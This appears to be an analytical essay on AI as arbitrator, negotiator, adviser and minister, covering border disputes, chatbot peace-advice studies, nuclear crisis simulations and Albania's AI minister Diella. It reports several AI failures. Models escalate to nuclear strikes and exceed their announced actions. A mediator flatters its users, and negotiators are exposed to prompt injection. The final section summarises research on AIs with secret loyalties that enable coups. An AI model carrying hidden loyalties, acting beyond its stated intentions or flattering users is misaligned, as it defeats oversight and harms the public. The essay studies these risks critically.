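Ethiopia later accepted the border ruling only "in principle", and the two countries spent sixteen years in a state of neither war nor peace, according to The African Courier's *Ethiopia finally to accept boundary ruling to formally end war with Eritrea*. In 2018 a new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, fully accepted the same ruling that Meles had rejected. Ethiopia's government had changed, and so had its interest in better relations with Eritrea. Abiy and Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki, signed two agreements that year, in the first of which they promised to carry out the border decision.

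The reconciliation did not last. The border crossings closed again within months, according to Mereja Media's *Assab and the Red Sea dispute explained*. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought on the same side against Tigrayan forces from 2020 to 2022, then fell out. Eritrea has since moved closer to the Tigrayan forces, although it denies supporting them. allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Border Clashes Raise Fears of Regional War* (2026) reports that the two countries cut diplomatic ties in October 2026.

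Badme is again close to the front line. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded Eritrean troops leaving the town in mid-October and regaining it about a month later. On 26 November, Ethiopian forces and their local allies captured a nearby border village, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopian Army Gains Ground Near Eritrea* (2026). An Eritrean embassy official described Badme as "undisputed sovereign Eritrean territory" in Mereja Media's *Wazema Radio reports fighting in Badme* (2026). The commission's ruling gives that claim legal support. Accounts of who is fighting around the town still conflict. Abiy told parliament in late November that Ethiopia did not intend to invade Eritrea but was preparing in case of war, according to Arab News' *Fears of an Ethiopian-Eritrean clash after renewed border tensions* (2026).

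The larger dispute is now over access to the Red Sea, which the commission never considered. Ethiopia, with about 130 million people, is the world's most populous landlocked country, and Abiy wants that access. Eritrea fears that he will take its port of Assab by force. A researcher quoted in Eurasia Review's *Tensions Along Eritrea-Ethiopia Border Risk Erupting Into War* thinks this fear gives Eritrea a reason to keep conflict going inside Ethiopia, because an army busy at home has fewer troops to send to the coast. This resembles Fearon's case of a country that acts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Abiy could promise never to seize the port, but Eritrea would have no way to hold him or his successors to that promise.

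An arbitrator can settle only the question that the parties submit. In 2000, a superintelligence might have warned that a ruling on the land border would leave Ethiopia without a secure route to the sea, and proposed a wider bargain that guaranteed Ethiopia the use of the port of Assab. It would have been most useful as an adviser on the terms of the agreement, before the parties appointed arbitrators.

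### Brčko, where outsiders could enforce the award

The war in Bosnia left a similar dispute over Brčko, a town in the narrow corridor that joins the two halves of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb part of the country. The other part, the Bosniak and Croat Federation, wanted the town back because Serb forces had driven out most of its non-Serb residents. The 1995 Dayton peace talks almost failed over Brčko before the parties agreed to leave the dispute to arbitration.

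Each side chose one arbitrator, and the president of the International Court of Justice chose the third, an American lawyer named Roberts Owen. If the three could not reach a majority, Owen's decision would prevail. The sides also let the tribunal apply fairness as well as law, a power that Ethiopia and Eritrea withheld from their commission.

Owen used this freedom to delay. In 1997 he put the town under an international supervisor, who could issue binding orders and remove officials who obstructed them. In its final award two years later, the tribunal found a way to share a town that had looked indivisible. It made the whole Brčko area a self-governing district that belongs to both sides, with its own police and no local armies.

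The Bosnian Serb assembly rejected the award but could do little about it. NATO-led troops were already in Bosnia, and the supervisor managed the transition locally. The tribunal also kept the power to alter its award, so a side that seriously obstructed the award risked losing its share of the district. The district was established in 2000, and the supervisor suspended his work in 2012 without formally closing the office.

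Brčko is probably the best precedent for giving an arbitrator real power over a peace settlement, but its conditions were unusual. Foreign troops had entered a small country at the end of a war, and powerful governments were willing to pay for years of supervision. An unelected foreign supervisor could overrule local politicians for more than a decade. Nobody offered to impose similar supervision on Ethiopia, which had a large army and did not consent to it. These differences would have remained even if an AI had written both rulings.

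### Treaty bodies that stay in place

Some treaties create a permanent body to interpret them or monitor compliance. States have given most of these bodies less power than the word "treaty" might suggest.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors compliance with the main treaty on civil and political rights. It can hear complaints from individuals if their country has accepted a separate protocol. Its conclusions, called "views", do not bind a state in the way a court judgment does, but they can still have an effect. In 1994 the committee found that Tasmania's laws against sex between men violated the right to privacy. Australia's parliament passed a law to override them the same year, and Tasmania repealed them in 1997.

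Trinidad and Tobago reacted differently when prisoners' complaints delayed executions. In 1998 it left the protocol and rejoined with a reservation that excluded death penalty cases. The committee decided that the reservation was invalid, so in 2000 the country left the protocol altogether. Unlike Australia's government, Trinidad's had not wanted to act on the committee's views. Better reasoning from the committee might have changed its mind, but nothing obliged the government to stay in the protocol and consider that reasoning.

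The World Trade Organization (WTO) went much further. Under the older trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. From 1995, rulings took effect automatically unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. If the loser did not comply, the winner could get permission to raise tariffs against it. A seven-member Appellate Body heard appeals on points of law, with three members on each case.

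The World Trade Organization's dispute system worked well enough for governments to care a great deal about what its Appellate Body decided. The United States complained that the body took too long and created obligations that no country had negotiated, for instance by restricting how the US calculated duties on unfairly cheap imports. The treaty did leave gaps that the judges had to fill. But their interpretations were very hard to correct, because amending the rules needs broad agreement among more than 160 members, whereas a legislature that dislikes how a central bank interprets its mandate can rewrite the law.

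The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking the appointment of new judges, which required the consent of every WTO country. It blocked all appointments from 2017, and as judges' terms ended, their number fell. By 11 December 2019 only one remained, and an appeal requires three. A country that lost a case could now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. Indonesia did this in 2022, after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU, China and others agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration instead, but this covers only countries that join.

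### An AI as negotiator or arbitrator

An AI arbitrator would not retire, so governments could not disable it by leaving seats empty. But they could refuse to pay for its computers, block updates to the model or vote to move it to a weaker system. They could also leave their troops where they were, as Ethiopia did. Some people hope that AI systems could make promises between states more believable by helping to enforce them, but governments would first have to give up these ways of disabling or defying the AI.

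Choosing the arbitrator would be harder, too. Ethiopia and Eritrea each picked two of the five commissioners, and Ethiopia's position was weaker because its own two choices had joined the unanimous ruling. With a single AI, the two countries could not each choose some of the decision-makers. If an American company had trained it, a government on bad terms with the United States would have grounds for suspicion even if every ruling was fair. A closer equivalent would be for each side to choose a system from a different developer and to treat a result as binding only if the systems agreed. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges if the developers had trained them on much the same text.

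An AI that negotiates for one side is easier to fit into existing practice. Its government could give it private instructions, keep the power to sign, and let the legislature vote on the finished text. Researchers have already tried language models as aids to mediators, which leaves people with even more authority. A government that used an AI negotiator would still risk revealing the least it would accept. A human envoy might give that away once, but an opponent with a copy of the model could rehearse the talks thousands of times to learn when it concedes.

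The case for binding authority is that refusals can be disastrous. Ethiopia's refusal to accept a boundary ruling kept its army and Eritrea's facing each other for sixteen years. Colombia's voters also rejected a settlement, but both sides were willing to reopen the text, and in less than two months negotiators produced a version that Congress would accept. The Algiers Agreement between Ethiopia and Eritrea had no procedure for revising a ruling that one government would not carry out, and the commission held that it had no power to negotiate over the boundary. Any mandate for an AI arbitrator would need to state who could ask it to reconsider a ruling and what each army should do in the meantime.

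## Language models tested on peace talks and crises

People in conflict zones already ask chatbots how to make peace, though no AI system has arbitrated a border or signed a treaty. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on negotiations in countries affected by conflict, has graded chatbots' answers twice. Every chatbot failed both times, though most scored higher the second time.

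### Two studies of chatbot advice

*AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) tested six chatbots on three requests for help drawn from IFIT's work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. Two separate teams of five IFIT researchers scored each answer from 0 to 10 on ten dimensions, such as whether the chatbot warned about the risks of its advice. A year later IFIT repeated the test with the same products and scenarios, and published the results in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026). The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

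| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 | +22.2 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 | +19.7 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 | +10.9 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 | +6.9 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 | +10.4 |

The main complaint in 2025 was that the chatbots gave advice without first making the basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential. If a community leader asked how to open talks with an armed group, for example, a mediator would want to know who else was involved, whether anyone had tried before, and what might happen to the leader if the talks became public. A chatbot that goes straight to a list of recommendations loses marks even if they are sensible.

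This may come from their design rather than a lack of ability, because companies build chatbots to be useful from the first reply. IFIT tested this by resending the Syria and Mexico requests to the same six chatbots with an added paragraph telling them to follow some basic practices before offering advice. The graders did not know which chatbot had written which answer, according to IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*. The main weaknesses became less severe, and IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) concluded that companies or users could achieve much of the improvement by adding a few sentences.

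So the low scores partly measured how companies had set up their products. Those defaults still matter, because a local peacemaker who opens a free chatbot will get them. But the test shows much less about negotiating skill. The graders judged written advice against professional standards. A paragraph of instructions can tell a model to ask questions, but the graders never saw what it would do with the answers, and nobody tried the advice in a real negotiation.

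The 2025 scores also come from free versions that are now old, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. IFIT's 2026 announcement lists product names but not model versions, so it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT's score nearly doubled because the model was more capable or because OpenAI had changed its defaults. I would not conclude much from the fall in Gemini's score either.

 With only three scenarios, one answer that scored 22 points lower would be enough to explain it.

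### Chairs, roommates and simulated disputes

Other researchers have tested AI systems as negotiators or mediators. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Each negotiator faced every other one, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

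Friendly, sympathetic negotiators reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, reaching more agreements earned them more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they got worse terms than colder negotiators. Dominant negotiators got better terms. An AI envoy would face the same trade-off, but failing to agree would do much more harm.

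Some tactics worked only because the other side was an AI. One was prompt injection, in which a message contains text that tricks the AI reading it into following the sender's commands. An AI envoy that knew the minimum terms its government would accept might reveal them after one such message.

In other respects, these negotiations were very unlike talks to end a war. A buyer who walked away only missed out on a chair, the researchers had set the value of each outcome, and nobody could break the deal afterwards.

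In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked for eight to ten minutes with an AI mediator that ran on GPT-4o, and the other 18 talked with a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose by 0.67 with the AI and 0.64 with the professional. The AI also estimated the students' preferences with 36% less error.

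But the AI agreed with people too readily. About 37% of its messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward, while those who talked to a person rated them as less important. New instructions reduced the AI's share of affirming messages to about 17%.

A mediator who makes each side more attached to its demands could reduce the number of settlements that both would accept, and in a war there might be none left. Otherwise, the study applies only loosely to peace talks, because it measured how prepared the students felt, and their imaginary roommates could not hurt them.

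*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested AI mediators in a setting somewhat closer to diplomacy. The researchers used AI to turn real disputes into 40 scenarios in eight fields, including international conflict. Language models played the parties, and the researchers kept only scenarios that ended in deadlock in all three runs without a mediator. The AI mediator saw the public conversation but had to infer what each party privately wanted.

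The score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

gain = (agreement with a mediator − agreement without one) / (1 − agreement without one)

Agreement is scored from 0 to 1. If the parties reach 0.4 by themselves and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, or a third. The best of the eight models averaged about that. Results varied sharply with the parties' tempers, cultures and bargaining styles, so a model with a good average could still do badly with angry people.

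Closing a third of the gap is a respectable result in disputes designed to be difficult, but only five of the 40 scenarios were international, and the parties were language models following a description. A real commander may have soldiers who refuse to disarm, or may use the talks to gain time for an attack.

### What mediators and diplomats do with AI

Mediators seem to want AI to help with their workload more than to replace them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a workshop with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *AI and the Future of Mediation* that participants struggled most with scattered information and the number of parties in modern conflicts. AI could help by translating, summarising, exploring scenarios and monitoring signed agreements.

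The participants worried about confidentiality, trust and the risk that AI would misrepresent what someone had said. These are serious problems even for a very accurate system. A rebel leader who suspects that private remarks will end up on a foreign company's servers may stop making them. Atalan and colleagues recommend that mediators stay in control, and that organisations start with a small trial of a tool for simulating scenarios.

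An earlier CSIS project, described in *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, illustrates why someone has to check the output. Researchers gave a language model 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks over Ukraine, then asked it for three draft treaties. The most limited draft required Russian troops to leave Ukraine but offered Ukraine no security guarantees and no international monitoring. The most ambitious one proposed that Russia and Ukraine promise to defend each other. Such drafts can help analysts think about their options, but a text that combines familiar clauses from past treaties may be unacceptable to both governments.

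The United Nations used an AI platform called Remesh in Libya's peace process in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. According to a Bloomberg column that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian, Remesh collected and analysed the opinions of thousands of citizens, worked on ordinary mobile phones and handled local dialects. It reached more people than traditional consultations could have, but it did not decide what to do with their views.

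The same column describes an assistant that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built with open-source software. It keeps speeches, transcripts and other documents in a searchable database, and he joked that he no longer dares to switch it off. He also said that people can delegate work but not responsibility. The joke is hard to reconcile with that rule, because a minister who can't work without an assistant is in a poor position to question its output.

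Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that a negotiator can show an AI a draft agreement and ask how it could "better reflect Russia's stance" (TASS, *AI assists in preparing for talks*). He added that people need to check the results (Minval Politika, *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам*, 2026). Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main contacts with the American envoys working on the war in Ukraine, but Gândul notes that he did not say whether he had used AI in those talks.

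This is not improper, because a government's lawyers do the same job. But an AI adviser can be capable and reliable without being neutral. If each side uses one, both may come to the talks with better arguments for positions that are still incompatible.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

When talks fail, leaders may ask an AI what to do next. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

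One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and invasion to a nuclear attack on cities. Nuclear options had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and only the side that had the accident knew the change was unintended.

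In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack or went further. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves, and after only 18% of moves that used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

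| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into it.

A government that tested GPT-5.2 or Claude only in calm conditions would have got the wrong impression of either model. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In one game against Gemini, it held back for most of 18 turns, but on the last turn it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated them to all-out war. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range, which included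 the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

### How much the game explains

The rules encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A country that proposed a ceasefire while the other continued a full-scale assault lost ground. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. Nuclear strikes also weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won.

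The games also gave the two sides no way to sign a peace settlement. They ended when one side gained enough territory or surrendered, when both launched all-out nuclear attacks, or when time ran out. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of how these models would behave in peace talks.

The wording of the scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the effect of this wording is hard to separate from the effect of the deadlines, which both scenarios had.

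This doesn't explain everything. The scenarios without deadlines never told the models to use nuclear weapons, but models still used tactical ones in eight of those nine games. In the ninth, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side fired a nuclear weapon. So different models behaved very differently under the same rules. But 21 games are too few for precise comparisons, and newer models have replaced all three. The models may also have recognised that they were in a game and played to win.

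*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the effect of wording. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. They rarely chose actual use. Gemini chose it most often, 1.9% of the time.

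The number of decisions in each game can explain part of the difference between this result and nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games. A game contained about 31 decisions, and a model that chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, independently at each decision, would do so at least once in about 45% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models, the scoring rules and the way each side reacted to the other. If a government consulted an AI throughout a long crisis, a small risk in each answer could add up to a large one.

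The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three did so more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A committee could cope with this by asking the same question many times and in several forms, but if the AI had binding authority, its first answer might take effect.

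### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jensen and colleagues note that Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have also made some form of this commitment. That leaves two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea.

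In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the US–Chinese agreement a valuable first step but think much work remains. The agreement covers the decision to launch, but not the warning system that reports an attack or the adviser that lists possible responses. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little choice but to rely on them.

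In September 2026, experts from both countries proposed more detailed rules. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different amounts of automation. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has officially endorsed these proposals.

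Governments may find it easier to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons themselves. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Promising to keep people in charge is a much smaller concession than giving up missiles, but it is harder for a rival to check.

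The promise will be harder to keep if AI judgement becomes better than human judgement. Two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss that possibility in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Today, a government can defend human control by pointing out that models give unstable answers. If a future system made fewer mistakes than any president, the government would need another reason, such as the belief that only a person can be accountable for such a decision.

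### Why foreign policy is hard to test

There is very little public research on AI in foreign policy. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026 and found only 12 relevant papers. They searched mainly titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some. Governments may also have run tests in secret, since revealing how an AI adviser performs could help an opponent exploit it.

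They give three reasons why good tests are hard to design. First, negotiators can propose almost anything, including changes to the institutions that enforce the rules, so no list of possible moves is complete. Second, governments hide what they want, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Third, there is no single measure of success, because a government may want security, trade and re-election at the same time.

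Pozniak and Sania therefore suggest dividing diplomatic work into smaller tasks and testing each one, with people putting the results together. Researchers could check whether an AI translates a proposal accurately, notices that two clauses conflict or correctly reports what each party has said. They could also check whether it points out a difficult trade-off instead of leaving it out of a confident recommendation. The people combining the results would still choose which village to give up in return for a ceasefire, and testing the separate tasks would not show whether an AI could make that choice well.

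## Albania's AI minister and the Emirates' AI cabinet adviser

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system, Diella, the title of minister. Its prime minister promised that Diella would end corruption in public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. The United Arab Emirates has put AI advisers in its cabinet and on the boards of federal agencies, but none of them is a minister.

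### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for documents and services. AKSHI, the National Agency for the Information Society, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September, according to official figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

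On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet and help make Albania's tenders "100% free of corruption". Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described a system that would assess every bid independently. Rama also said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). He had good reason to want such a system, because Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and the European Commission regularly criticises its procurement.

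Parliament approved the cabinet a week later, after watching a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. In the translation broadcast in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), the avatar says it has no personal interests and has come to help people, not replace them. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

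Diella has the title of minister but no ministry, staff or budget of its own. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also described AI in procurement as a goal for the following year.

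The government now says officials will always make the final decision on a tender, so even the finished system would only advise them. In November 2026 Diella presented a plan for centralised procurement in another video, and Rama announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella, according to 24 Ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. Albania has therefore not yet tested whether an AI can award contracts honestly.

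### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have also charged two owners of technology companies, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. These details come from an Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) investigation summarised in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

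One of the allegations involves a kidnapping. A technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders says that in August 2025 men put a hood over his head, threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints, and let him go once he agreed. Prosecutors suspect that the same criminal group organised the kidnapping, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*.

No court has convicted any of the suspects. The tenders that prosecutors think the group rigged did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reported in September 2026 that there was no sign anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

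Some outlets have made claims that go beyond this evidence. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. BB.lv's *Albania's Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence Suspected of Bribery* (2025) carried an invented story that Diella had taken €1.3 million. Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?* traces the story to a Croatian satirical website.

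The real case still bears on what an AI could do about corruption, because officials can rig a tender before any bid arrives. If they write requirements that only one company can meet, even a program that applies them impartially will give that company the contract. If the prosecutors are right, the group kidnapped a rival because it feared his complaints. Losing bidders would also need a safe way to complain about an AI's decisions.

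### Why the court let the title stand

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. The decrees made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". The members argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister new duties without any basis in the constitution. The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

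It did so mostly on procedural grounds (Radio Nacional, 2026). The members had asked the court to review the decrees as general rules, but the judges held that these parts of the decrees were addressed only to the prime minister and created no new powers or institutions by themselves. The court also decided that the members could not bring the case as a dispute over which institution holds which powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees had taken away.

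The opposition had also complained that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister. The court replied that the decrees had not made it one. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges describing Diella as a program that has no legal capacity and cannot act independently. They also say it is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The rules on who may become a minister, and on conflicts of interest, therefore do not apply to it. The court considers Diella a tool that officials can use to process tender data faster.

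ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court did not find that the appointment was constitutional. Diella kept its title largely because it had no power. If the decrees had let it award contracts, much of the court's reasoning would have counted against them.

The judges also set limits on any use of AI in government:

- Using an AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a power that the constitution or a statute gives to an official.
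- The use of AI in exercising public power needs a clear legal basis, above all where the results could affect people's rights.
- People and institutions must supervise the system, protect personal data and guard against discrimination.
- They must be able to suspend it if there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data.
- Responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power.

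Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the substance of the case and struck down the provisions, because a minister has to be a human being who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they did not accept that the title of minister was only a matter of image, since it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

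Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the decrees were not general rules. This judge warned that by addressing questions the opposition had not asked, the court might prevent anyone from raising them later. The majority did not need its remarks on AI to reject the case, so a future court may feel free to depart from them.

### Could software legally hold an office?

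The majority and the dissenters disagreed about Diella's title, but under neither view could software hold an office in its own right. Laws on public office generally assume that the holder is a person who can take an oath, resign, lose a vote of confidence or go to prison. The treaty rule that "a person or persons" must represent a state makes the same assumption.

A legislature could try to get around this by giving an AI legal personality, as it does for companies. But a company has directors whom a court can punish and owners who lose money when it pays a fine. An AI would need someone to fill those roles, and that person would in effect hold the office.

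It would be easier to keep people in office and let them follow the AI's advice. The members of the FOMC could probably adopt an AI's recommended rate at every meeting without any change in the law, and they would be accountable for the result. The Albanian court's limits seem to allow this if officials really supervise the system, but they could not do so if nobody on the committee could understand its reasoning.

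### The Emirates' AI advisers

The Emirates appointed a human minister for artificial intelligence in 2017. The country's National Artificial Intelligence System has been an advisory member of the boards of federal agencies and state companies since January 2026. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet launched its own AI adviser, made up of 32 specialised AI agents. Middle East AI News reports that the agents analyse laws and policies, estimate their effects on society, compare what other countries do and track whether ministries carry out the cabinet's decisions.

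At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the help of AI agents, "within a governed framework". The announcement doesn't specify how much of a decision the agents may prepare or what ministers have to check before it takes effect.

Officials credit an earlier AI project with speeding up the drafting of laws by up to 70%. The report in Middle East AI News, which relies on the prime minister's account on X, gives that figure both as the project's aim and as its result. Even if the project achieved it, faster drafting doesn't show that the laws were better or that ministers took the AI's advice. The cabinet also reviewed figures for 2025, including 308 million digital transactions and 92% satisfaction with the most important services, but these describe online services in general, before the cabinet had its adviser.

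To measure the adviser's influence, researchers would need a record of what it recommended before each meeting and what the cabinet then decided. Frequent agreement would still be hard to interpret, because the system might have persuaded the ministers or learned to recommend what they already wanted. The most useful cases would be those in which ministers stated a view beforehand and then changed it.

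The Emirati government plans to use AI for more than advice. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that half of government sectors and services would use AI agents within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. During that time, the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. This gives ministers a personal reason to rely on AI and little reason to report that its advice was poor.

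Albania's opposition could at least challenge Diella in court and question Rama about it in parliament. The Emirates does not allow political parties, and its Federal National Council, half of whose members the rulers appoint, can only advise on legislation. If the cabinet's AI served the rulers at the public's expense, few people inside the country would be able to object.

### Capturing an official that cannot be bribed

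Rama is right that nobody can bribe Diella with cash, but people who control an AI don't need to bribe it, because they can change its training, its instructions or the data it receives.

Suppose an AI scores two bids to build a road. Company A asks for €9 million and gets 70 points out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for €10 million and gets 90. Company A gets 100 points for price because its bid is lower, and company B gets 90 because €9 million is 90% of €10 million.

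| Weight on price and quality | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 91 | 90 | A |
| 60% and 40% | 88 | 90 | B |

A small change in the weights makes the road €1 million more expensive, and whoever made the change can say they wanted a better road. With a language model, the change could be a single sentence telling it to value experience with government projects, and the effect would be harder to calculate.

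Someone who bribes officials has to find a willing one for each tender, and each may later become a witness, but one change to an AI's instructions could affect every tender in the country. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker notes, so an Albanian government could in principle alter the program that checks its contracts. A New York Times article republished by AlfaPress raises the possibility of someone programming an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Dr. Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in the article, understood the scepticism but pointed out that the government had not interfered in the investigation of AKSHI.

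The people in charge can also change an AI's job. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice AKSHI used for the avatar, is suing the government. She says she agreed to play an assistant on a website and learned from the television news that the avatar had become a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and officials may leak the plan or quietly fail to carry it out. If AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controlled those systems could seize power without these people's help.

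The simplest way to do this would be for a head of government to deploy AI systems that openly obey one person. A group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan against everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, where the people who build an AI train it to behave properly in ordinary use but serve them when it matters. If that AI then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Armies and ministries that thought they had bought neutral systems might all depend on AIs loyal to the same few people.

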